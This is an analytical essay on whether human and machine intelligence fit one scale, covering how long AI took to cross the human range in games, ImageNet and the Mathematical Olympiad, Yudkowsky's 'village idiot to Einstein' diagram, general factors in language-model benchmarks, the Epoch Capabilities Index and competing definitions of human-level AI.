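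*The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, disputes the inference that people with similar brains must have similar abilities. In an extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain may have much the same structure as a healthy one but be unable to do anything. Runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest can run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Harmful mutations also arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability whether or not the human brain was hard to improve on. Likewise, a machine can be hard to design or improve even though breaking a random part usually makes it worse.

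The same AI Impacts page collects evidence that the range of human ability is wide. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. These figures are only suggestive, as AI Impacts acknowledges, because training, motivation and specialised skills may account for much of the difference.

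The step from distance to speed needs a further assumption. Bostrom's own formula in *Superintelligence* is

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If both stay constant, the time needed to cross a gap is

time = distance × recalcitrance ÷ optimisation power

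The diagram shows only distance, so it cannot support a forecast of speed on its own. A gap one-tenth as long would take just as much time to cross if each unit of progress were ten times as hard.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts (2020) estimated how long computers took to go from human beginner level to top human level in five tasks. The table below also gives the time from the first attempt to beginner level.

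| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years to cross | Years from first attempt to beginner level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | about 0 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | under 19 |
| English draughts (checkers) | between 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 | 4 to 10 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | about 20 | about 0 |
| ImageNet (naming objects in photographs) | 2012 (untrained person) | 2015 (trained person) | 3 | over 14 |

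If the village idiot and Einstein were close together on the ladder, machines should have spent much longer below the human range than inside it. Only ImageNet fits this prediction. In the four games, machines spent longer inside the human range than below it.

The quality of these estimates varies a good deal. Chess has the best measure, the Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated R who meets an opponent rated S has an expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, of

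E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, the highest on record in 2020. A player who leads by 400 rating points should score ten points for every one the opponent scores. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of AI's climb through this range from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave a 1957 program about 800 points without stating a source. The climb ended 49 years later, in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 and the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not prove that a player is stronger overall. Counting from 1957 to that match would still give 40 years.

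Early Go programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings, and Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses that they were better than human beginners by 1987. She calculates her end point from later results. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in a three-game match, and a version announced that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Under the Elo formula the odds multiply, so if the May version would have won 11 per cent of its games against Ke, the October version's odds against him would be (89/11) × (11/89) = 1, or even. If the May version would have won more than 11 per cent, the October version would be stronger than Ke.

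AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) bases its estimate on the period from Arthur Samuel's checkers program to a 1994 match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. The paper takes most of its dates from Wikipedia and calls the data somewhat unreliable.

StarCraft is a video game in which players build armies and direct them in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the starting date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end point is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional 5–0 who had come about 13th in that year's championship circuit. Scientific American reported that critics called the matches unfair. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar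 to humans* emphasises that people have limited attention and must decide what to look at as part of the game. This version of AlphaStar could see all the visible parts of the map at once, and the same professional beat a version that had to move a camera around the map as people do. The twenty-year figure is therefore the time AI took to reach a strong professional level under favourable conditions, not superhuman play.

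The estimate that AI took three years to cross the human range on ImageNet depends on very few people. The test allows five guesses at what a photograph shows. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) bases its untrained human level on five people who took the test informally and had a median error rate of 19 per cent. Its trained level comes from one person who had studied the categories and had an error rate of 5.1 per cent. A neural network called AlexNet passed the untrained level in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, and another network passed the trained level in 2015 with about 4.5 per cent.

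### Why board games may mislead

Chess and Go have had professional players for generations, who study the game from childhood, but hardly anybody has practised sorting photographs into a thousand categories. If people competed at it internationally, the best human would probably be better than one diligent researcher, and machines would have needed longer than three years to catch up. The long time machines took to cross the range of human skill in board games may therefore reflect how far practice can take people more than how much their underlying intelligence varies.

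The dates also depend on both the difficulty of a task and the history of computing. A chess programmer in 1957 had an extremely slow machine, and for decades few people worked on the problem. Today's developers have far more hardware and money, so they could make an equal amount of progress in less time.

The documented cases are also skewed towards long crossings of the human range, because researchers started working on chess and draughts when machines were weak and continued for decades. Calculating machines seem to have crossed the human range in arithmetic much faster, but AI Impacts had not investigated arithmetic closely enough to include it. The length of a crossing also depends heavily on where the measurement starts. IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to beating the best player in 2011, but AI Impacts guesses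 that the full range from a beginner would have taken at least a decade.

Every program in the table was also built by people for one task. Good's argument concerns a machine that designs better successors, which none of these programs did. The crossing times are good evidence against the idea that machines cross any human range almost instantly, but much weaker evidence about an AI that can do research.

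### The Mathematical Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

In 2025, Gemini reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school contest with six problems worth seven points each. This case is more recent and does not involve a board game.

| Year | System | Reported result | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google's AlphaProof, with a separate geometry program | 4 of 6 problems, 28 points | Mathematicians working with Google |
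| 2025 | A version of Google's Gemini | 5 of 6 problems, 35 points | The Olympiad's own graders |
| 2025 | An experimental OpenAI model | 5 of 6 problems, 35 points | Company claim |
| 2026 | A model from Xiaohongshu | Full marks | Company claim |

Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* describes AlphaProof as a specialised system for writing formal proofs. AlphaProof worked under different conditions from the student contestants. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the system needed up to three days for some of them, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

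The 2025 results came from language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. The Independent quotes the Olympiad's president confirming Google's 35 points. OpenAI tried the same problems on its own, without entering the contest, and published its result before Google did, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). GMA News reports that five students got full marks that year, so the best students still scored higher than the models.

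Two Chinese companies made the first announcements for 2026. Xiaohongshu, which runs the social network RedNote, said its model was the first language model to get full marks under the Olympiad's official judging process. Huawei said its system, Celia, had shown "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities" in several fields of mathematics. Both claims come from the companies themselves. Seven of the 666 students in Shanghai also got full marks, so even if Xiaohongshu's claim is accurate, its model matched the best students rather than surpassed them. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* noted that other laboratories might publish scores in the following days.

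The contest is a coarse measure of progress, although going from four problems to six in two years looks steady and fairly fast. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 medals showed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. If the sixth problem had been slightly easier, the same models might have got full marks in 2025.

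The Olympiad also covers only part of the human range in mathematics. Most adults would score zero, and professional mathematicians work for months or years on problems that may have no solution. An earlier test helps to cover the lower part of the range. In October 2021 OpenAI reported that its best system solved 55 per cent of a set of primary-school word problems, while a small group of children aged 9 to 12 solved 60 per cent. Google's gold medal came less than four years later. The comparison is rough because the systems and tests differ, but it suggests that AI moved through this range much faster than it did in chess and much more slowly than Bostrom's "few moments".

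### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

In 2025 an X user wrote that the main lesson of recent years was that the "tiny gap" chart was completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that the crossing had taken less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models released in 2024. He also said he had won the one clear bet his peers had offered him.

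Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years, roughly the time since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. If the crossing began in 2024, only about a year had passed. The end point is also unclear, because winning an Olympiad medal is not equivalent to devising the theory of relativity.

He most likely meant a bet with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their predictions about the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave an AI an 8 per cent chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. Google's medal settled this in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano also gave an AI a 4 per cent chance of solving the contest's hardest problem, which neither Google nor OpenAI managed in 2025.

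Christiano had agreed that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit if he won. A bit here is a factor of two in the odds:

log₂(16% ÷ 8%) = 1

Someone who had trusted the two men equally should afterwards trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's. That gain is modest because both had thought a gold medal unlikely. The bet also concerned a date, so someone who expected AI to enter the human range early but move through it slowly could have predicted gold by 2025 too.

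Yudkowsky's reply started an argument on LessWrong, a forum where people have discussed his ideas since 2009. One commenter wrote that the diagram was the most obvious example of how wrong Yudkowsky and his colleagues had been about AI. Adam Scholl answered that the essay was instead arguing that the familiar differences in intelligence between people, or between people and animals, reveal little about how large differences can be in principle. The commenter accepted this and withdrew the criticism, but Yudkowsky said the withdrawal was unnecessary. His concession was about the time from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", not about the space above Einstein.

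Scholl's reading fits the 2008 text, which contains no dates or durations. But Yudkowsky used the diagram in lectures on the intelligence explosion, and Bostrom and later readers of Yudkowsky took it as a forecast of how fast AI would advance. Yudkowsky's reply shows that he, too, had expected a faster crossing.

### Does training on human writing explain the slow crossing?

Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, suggested that the delay came from training language models to imitate human text. The internet contains an enormous amount of ordinary writing, so a model quickly reaches roughly ordinary human performance. Examples of exceptional thinking are much rarer, so further progress is slower. On this view, the distance between the village idiot and Einstein may still be short, and an AI that did not learn by imitation could cross it quickly.

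Ryan Greenblatt replied that measured performance had not slowed down. Models kept improving fairly smoothly as developers used more computing power, and the length of the tasks they could complete also grew fairly smoothly. Ruthenis answered that he was interested in a single training run. A model goes from random numbers to roughly human performance in one run lasting months, but each improvement after that requires people to do new research.

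How quickly computers passed through the human range in chess depends on whether one counts years of research or hours of training. Programmers needed about 49 years to take computers through that range. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and no human games, and played against itself on thousands of specialised processors. After about four hours of training, it had passed through the whole human range and was stronger than Stockfish, a program that no human could beat. This was possible only because researchers had spent decades developing the methods and the hardware, and because a chess program gets an immediate signal of who won. Most scientific work has no comparable signal, so AlphaZero makes Ruthenis's suggestion plausible but doesn't show that it holds outside games.

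Another commenter explained the slow crossing by separating intelligence from knowledge. Language models have read far more than any person, so they can perform well even if they learn poorly from each example. A person improves much more from a thousand games of chess than a program does. If this is right, the models have been climbing by accumulating knowledge, which is not what the diagram was about. But intelligence would be hard to test if it excluded most of what people use to solve problems.

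### Are a few years still fast?

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders argue that AI crossing the human range in a few years confirms the diagram. One wrote that the best language models could barely reason until late 2024, and that two of them had reached gold-medal scores about eight months later. This is very quick on the scale of evolution, or even of the history of computing.

Five years is slow compared with what people in this debate used to predict, so calling it fast replaces their prediction with a weaker one. In his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky defined a "fast" rise in AI capability as one that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The blogger Scott Alexander later illustrated a sudden takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, by 1 February.

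People who expected AI to pass through the range of human ability in weeks concluded that nobody would have time to react to mistakes. If it takes several years instead, there is time to study each generation of models, but legislators may be regulating systems that are already out of date. The European Union needed more than three years to turn its draft AI Act of April 2021 into law. Over about the same period, AI went from solving primary-school word problems to solving most of an Olympiad paper.

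Yudkowsky and Alexander were also describing a later stage, in which AI does the research that improves it. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Neither had happened by 2025, so that stage could still look far away. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that the takeoff had not begun and that predictions about its speed remained untested.

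### Room above the best human

In chess, performance can go well beyond that of the best person. The top program in July 2020 was rated 3558, which is 676 points above the highest human rating. By the Elo formula, it would score about 49 points for every one scored by a player with that human rating. Programs opened this gap in the 14 years after 2006, and it equals about a third of the roughly 2,080 points between a human beginner and the champion. The comparison is rough because people and programs mostly play in separate pools. AI Impacts knows of no particular upper limit to chess performance.

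In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides in draughts leads to a draw, and found a strategy that guarantees at least a draw. Even a vastly more intelligent player could not beat that strategy, although such a player might be better at exploiting a weak opponent's mistakes. How far AI can surpass people depends on the task, and for most tasks that matter nobody knows the limit.

Yudkowsky also argues from physics that there is room above human intelligence. Signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at about 150 metres per second, about one two-millionth of the speed of light. He concludes that a brain running a million times as fast as a human one is physically possible, and it would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. That speed would help enormously in mathematics but less in medicine, where researchers have to wait five years to learn whether a drug works after five years.

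### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Even if intelligence well above the human level is possible, AI's current methods may not lead there. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised this objection in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. The computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress in AI as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

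In Dreyfus's analogy, a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon gets nearer with every branch, and a graph of his height would rise steadily until he reached the top of the tree. Dreyfus argues that improvement on a measure does not show that the same method can reach the goal. People who picture intelligence as a ladder have already assumed that the method will keep working, because each rung of a ladder leads to the next.

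The history of chess programs partly supports Hubert Dreyfus, who compared progress in AI to climbing a tree to reach the moon. He was too pessimistic about chess itself, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program called Mac Hack. But the methods Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov did not produce a machine that could do much else.

Language models are harder to dismiss in this way, because the same model can translate, write programs and solve Olympiad problems. This breadth makes it less likely that they are near the top of a small tree, but it doesn't show how far the method will go. A critic who uses Dreyfus's image against them needs to name a task they will fail at no matter how much data and computing power developers add, so that others can test the claim on later models.

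## Can human and machine abilities be put on one scale?

Some philosophers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity in the way that the height a man has climbed up a tree is. Those who defend a single scale mostly cite statistical evidence that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that the same is true of AI models.

### The case against the linear model

The linear model of intelligence assumes that all minds can be placed on one scale, from less to more intelligent. The usual forecast that narrow, single-task systems will give way to human-level AI and then to superintelligence depends on this assumption. Talk of exponential growth in intelligence also depends on it, because a growth curve has to plot a quantity.

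The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the model. They consider "human-level" a poor mark on any scale. The mark shifts, since people regarded chess as a height of human intellect until a machine mastered it. It is vague, because if one way of weighting every kind of task gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible set of weights would give a very different number. It is also human-centred. Apes presumably have general intelligence although they can't spell, and people can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

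Chilson and Schwitzgebel's deeper objection is that the total may not correspond to anything real. Working out the shapes of objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of intelligent processing, yet it may have little in common with solving verbal puzzles. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel see only arbitrary ways to weight them.

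Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which far exceeds people at some tasks, falls below them at others, and sometimes combines brilliant work with an error that few people would make. Their main example is image classifiers, which can mislabel a photograph after a change that no person would notice. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the program never learned the concept, but Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to features in images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a system is unintelligent, just as optical illusions don't prove that people are unintelligent. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score doesn't prove that a system is broadly capable.

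Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of fellow philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls today's chatbots "savant systems". In her view, these systems surpass people in some ways but struggle with tasks most adults find basic, such as counting. She warns that anyone who waits for AI to behave just like a person before worrying about superintelligence may be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people have often used the word "savant" to stereotype autistic people.

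The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar objection in a 2017 essay, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and gave the example of a squirrel that remembers where it buried thousands of acorns. But almost any plausible weighting of abilities puts a person far ahead of a squirrel, so having many dimensions doesn't make every comparison meaningless.

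A total can still be useful even though someone has to choose the weights. Statisticians who calculate inflation have to decide how much rent counts compared with bread, but if most prices rise together, any sensible set of weights gives a similar answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they write that a linear scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that correlations between abilities are weak. Researchers would have to measure those correlations to find out whether they are weak.

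### When the weights matter

Suppose a person and an AI take three tests, each marked out of 100. A later version of the AI then takes the same tests.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, task 3 counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| AI | 99 | 85 | 30 | 71.3 | 61.0 |
| Later AI | 99 | 85 | 81 | 88.3 | 86.5 |

With equal weights, the first AI is slightly ahead of the person. Counting the third task twice puts the person well ahead. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, the AI leads whenever

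29w₁ + 25w₂ − 50w₃ > 0

If the first two weights are 1, the lead disappears when w₃ reaches 54/50, or 1.08. An examiner who thinks the third task matters 10 per cent more than each of the others would rank the person first.

For the later AI, the last term changes from −50w₃ to +1w₃. Every term is now positive, so the AI leads under any positive weights, even if the third task gets almost all the weight. A jagged profile, with some scores far above the human ones and others below, therefore prevents a ranking only until one side leads on every task. The AI's lead can still be very uneven, as it is here.

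For the same reason, the concept of superintelligence does not depend on the linear model. Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and a system could meet this definition without anyone adding up its scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this outcome is unlikely and predict that people will keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from the brain's. This forecast about technology could be wrong even if they are right to reject a single scale.

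### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even very different ones. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Researchers summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. In people it typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent.

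The share follows almost directly from the correlations. If a researcher gives K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the largest component accounts for

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.45, this gives 5.95 ÷ 12, or about 50 per cent. Twelve unrelated tests would give 8 per cent.

Different intellectual skills have an average correlation near 0.5. That is hard to reconcile with the view of the psychologist Howard Gardner, on whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely, that these skills correlate poorly. The general factor also predicts how well people do at school and at work, as Krakauer points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). But it leaves about half the variation in skills unexplained, so people with the same IQ can have very different talents.

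Krakauer also separates the statistical factor from the theory that a single mental capacity causes it. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the factor can appear without any such capacity. If every test draws on many small abilities, any two tests will share some of them, and their scores will correlate. A general factor is therefore good evidence that one number can summarise people's scores, but much weaker evidence that the number measures something in the brain.

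### General factors in language models

Ilić and Gignac treated 591 language models as test-takers and collected their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialised knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation, more than it does in people.

Part of the difference has ordinary explanations. Models don't get tired, so a test can contain hundreds or thousands of questions and measure performance with very little error. None of the 12 tests covered spatial ability, which a full human IQ test would include. But even among the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard human test, the average correlation is only 0.55 to 0.60. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four distinct abilities beneath the general factor, but that statistical model failed. They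 leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the AI models have already learned.

A smaller study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors among 29 models and 27 tasks: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, and a single scale cannot show both changes. The evidence is shaky, however, because the study's statistical model scored 0.70 on a common measure of fit to the data, whereas Ilić and Gignac required 0.95.

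The *ADELE technical blog* cites these two studies as an example of what happens when tests don't cover most of the relevant abilities. A factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests measure. The two results also conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension and reasoning factors correlated at 0.51, so a general factor could sit above them, as it does above the narrower abilities in people.

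*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Krakauer found an even larger factor, accounting for 90 per cent of the variance, among 19 models that had scores on the same five benchmarks. But new models are better than old ones at nearly everything, and this alone makes scores correlate. Similarly, children's shoe size correlates with their vocabulary because both increase with age. To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and used only each model's distance above or below the line. The factor then accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. This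 matches the formula above, which gives (1 + 4 × 0.71) ÷ 5 for the average correlation of 0.71 among these distances. Models that score well for their release date on one benchmark therefore still tend to do so on the others.

He also argues that the factor has been weakening as developers specialise. Its share was 92 per cent among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven released in the following six months. With so few models, the fall could easily be due to which ones happened to have complete scores.

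His inference that models gain one ability at the expense of another needs even more caution. It rests on an average correlation of −0.24 between the benchmarks after he removed the general factor, but arithmetic alone would produce almost the same number. All five benchmarks contribute about equally to the factor, so removing it is like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders must add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of −1/4. Departures from that average are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at +0.59, which suggests that they share something beyond general ability.

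### Why a factor across models need not be the human one

Engine power explains much of why some cars accelerate, tow and climb hills better than others, and physical fitness explains much of the difference in how well people run, jump and swim. Each is a general factor within its own group, but together they don't provide a common scale for comparing cars with people.

A factor describes how the members of a group differ, so it can't show weaknesses that they all share. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary and the test contributes nothing to the factor. There can therefore be a strong general factor among models even if all of them obviously and completely lack some ability.

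The correlations also support different predictions for people and machines. A person who passes a law exam can almost certainly count the letters in a word, because people who master the harder skill have nearly always mastered the easier one. GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam in 2023, but it often miscounted letters. Its developers had trained it on text divided into tokens, so it never received words letter by letter as a human reader does.

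Krakauer gives several reasons why the correlations among models may have different causes from those among people. Developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train models on overlapping collections of internet text, and tune them for known benchmarks. When psychologists compare two groups on a test, they usually check for measurement invariance, which means that the same overall score predicts the same results on individual questions in both groups. People and language models would have to pass a similar check before one general score could rank them together, and the law exam suggests that the models of 2023 would have failed it.

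### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has used the correlations among benchmarks to build a single scale. Its *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank in mathematics is a fairly good guide to its rank in programming.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It has to deal with gaps in the data, because developers rarely test a new model on old benchmarks that every recent model passes. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains the solution, which is to assume that each model has one number for its capability, much as a chess player has an Elo rating, and that each benchmark has one number for its difficulty. Models that have taken several benchmarks then link the old tests to the new. Epoch AI's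 *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from AI models' scores alone. It then rescales the capability values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is at 150.

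Those two values are arbitrary, and Epoch AI warns that a score means nothing on its own, although differences between models' scores are meaningful. It compares the index to an IQ test and acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field.

The formula assumes a single scale for all models, so the index isn't proof that one exists. The assumption seems reasonable for language models, given how closely their scores agree. Even for these models, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, much smaller dimension of borderline significance. Models high on it seemed good at multi-step tasks but poor at vision and perhaps at mathematics.

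People fit the index far less well. Two of its benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4. One is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and the other is WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08. Imagine a person with no training in programming who scores 95 per cent on the puzzles and 20 per cent on WeirdML. Solving the formula for capability gives

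C = D + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α

which comes to about 159 for the puzzles and 128 for WeirdML. The same person would be well above GPT-5 on one benchmark and slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the other. An average of the two would conceal the most useful fact about the comparison, namely which work to give to whom.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to define intelligence without referring to people. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes their aim as a definition that applies to systems very different from humans. Their formula scores an agent, π, by how well it does in every environment, μ, that a computer could simulate:

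Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum covers all environments. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments therefore count far more than complicated ones, in keeping with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

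The formula includes no human test, so it avoids the charge of being human-centred. However, it is not a practical test, because no program can calculate K for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language chosen to describe the environments. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess is a very simple environment. If that command shortens the description from 20 bits to 5, the weight of chess rises from about one in a million to 1 in 32, and chess programs receive much higher intelligence scores.

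Hutter himself, with Jan Leike, proved in 2015 that the measure depends so heavily on the choice of language that they called it entirely subjective. They also proved that no agent can match another in every computable environment and beat it in at least one, because some environment will always reward the other agent's behaviour more. The later AI in the three-task example outranked the person under every weighting only because there were so few tasks.

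This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that no neutral scale is available. But it offers little comfort to people who hope to stay ahead of AI, because the environments in which the loser does better may not interest anyone. Far fewer of them involve tasks that people care about.

### Rising water and the jagged frontier

In a 1998 essay the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and the peaks include locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. The peak abilities were important for survival over millions of years, so evolution has had time to make people very good at them. Computers are rising water, which had already flooded the lowlands and reached the foothills when Moravec wrote. He expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

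In Moravec's picture, only the human landscape is uneven, because the water is at the same level everywhere. Each task has its own height, and machines can do it once the water rises above that height. Epoch AI's formula has the same structure, with capability as the water level and difficulty as the height of the land. This structure leads to a testable prediction that a machine able to do a hard task should already be able to do every easier one.

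Language models did not gain abilities in that order. They could write a sonnet before they could reliably count its letters, and they could hold a conversation, which belongs near Moravec's peak of social interaction, years before they could prove difficult theorems. Moravec was right, however, that machines would master arithmetic early and that physical skills would be hard for them.

The term "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, who tested 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some used GPT-4 and others worked without AI. On 18 tasks related to inventing and marketing a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced results that graders rated about 40 per cent higher. On another task, which required combining a company's spreadsheet with interview notes, about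 84 per cent of consultants without AI got the right answer, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right.

The tasks looked similarly difficult to people, so a consultant had little warning of where the model would fail. Because the researchers designed the spreadsheet task to fall outside GPT-4's abilities, the experiment shows that such gaps existed and could mislead professionals, but not how common they were in ordinary consulting.

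Visual puzzles offer some evidence about whether gaps of this kind are closing. François Chollet, an AI researcher, created the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to be easy for people and hard for machines. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent of them, and the company's costly o3 preview solved 88 per cent. ARC Prize published a harder set in March 2025, on which leading models initially scored below 5 per cent and the average human test-taker about 60 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77 per cent on this set in February 2026. That is above human level if the standard is the average test-taker, but not if it is what people can solve collectively, since ARC Prize had kept only puzzles that at least two people could solve.

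Both gaps closed within about a year of becoming a target for developers. It is harder to tell whether the total number of gaps is shrinking, because researchers design new benchmarks around whatever current models do badly. A new benchmark will therefore nearly always show a gap, which will nearly always have closed by the time the benchmark is old. A fair count would require someone to fix a list of tasks in advance, without knowing which ones would be hard for AI. Puzzles on a screen also reveal little about locomotion and hand-eye coordination, which Moravec expected machines to match last.

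### Three definitions of human-level AI

Some researchers have defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparing AI with people. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI" in 2023. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published "A Definition of AGI" in October 2025. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in a February 2026 *Nature* comment that human-level AI already exists.

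| Proposal | Human standard | How it combines tasks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Percentiles of skilled adults: 50th for "competent", 90th for "expert", 99th for "virtuoso" | The system must reach the level on most cognitive tasks | ChatGPT in 2023 was "emerging", one level below "competent" |
| A Definition of AGI | A well-educated adult | Ten abilities, worth 10 points each | GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent |
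| *Nature* comment | Ordinary people, none of whom can do everything | Sufficient breadth and depth, without a total | Current models qualify |

Morris and colleagues avoid weights by asking about "most" tasks, but the answer then depends on how the examiner divides the work into tasks. The first AI in the three-task example beats the person on two tasks out of three. If the examiner splits the third task into three smaller ones and the AI loses at each, it beats the person on only two out of five, although their abilities haven't changed.

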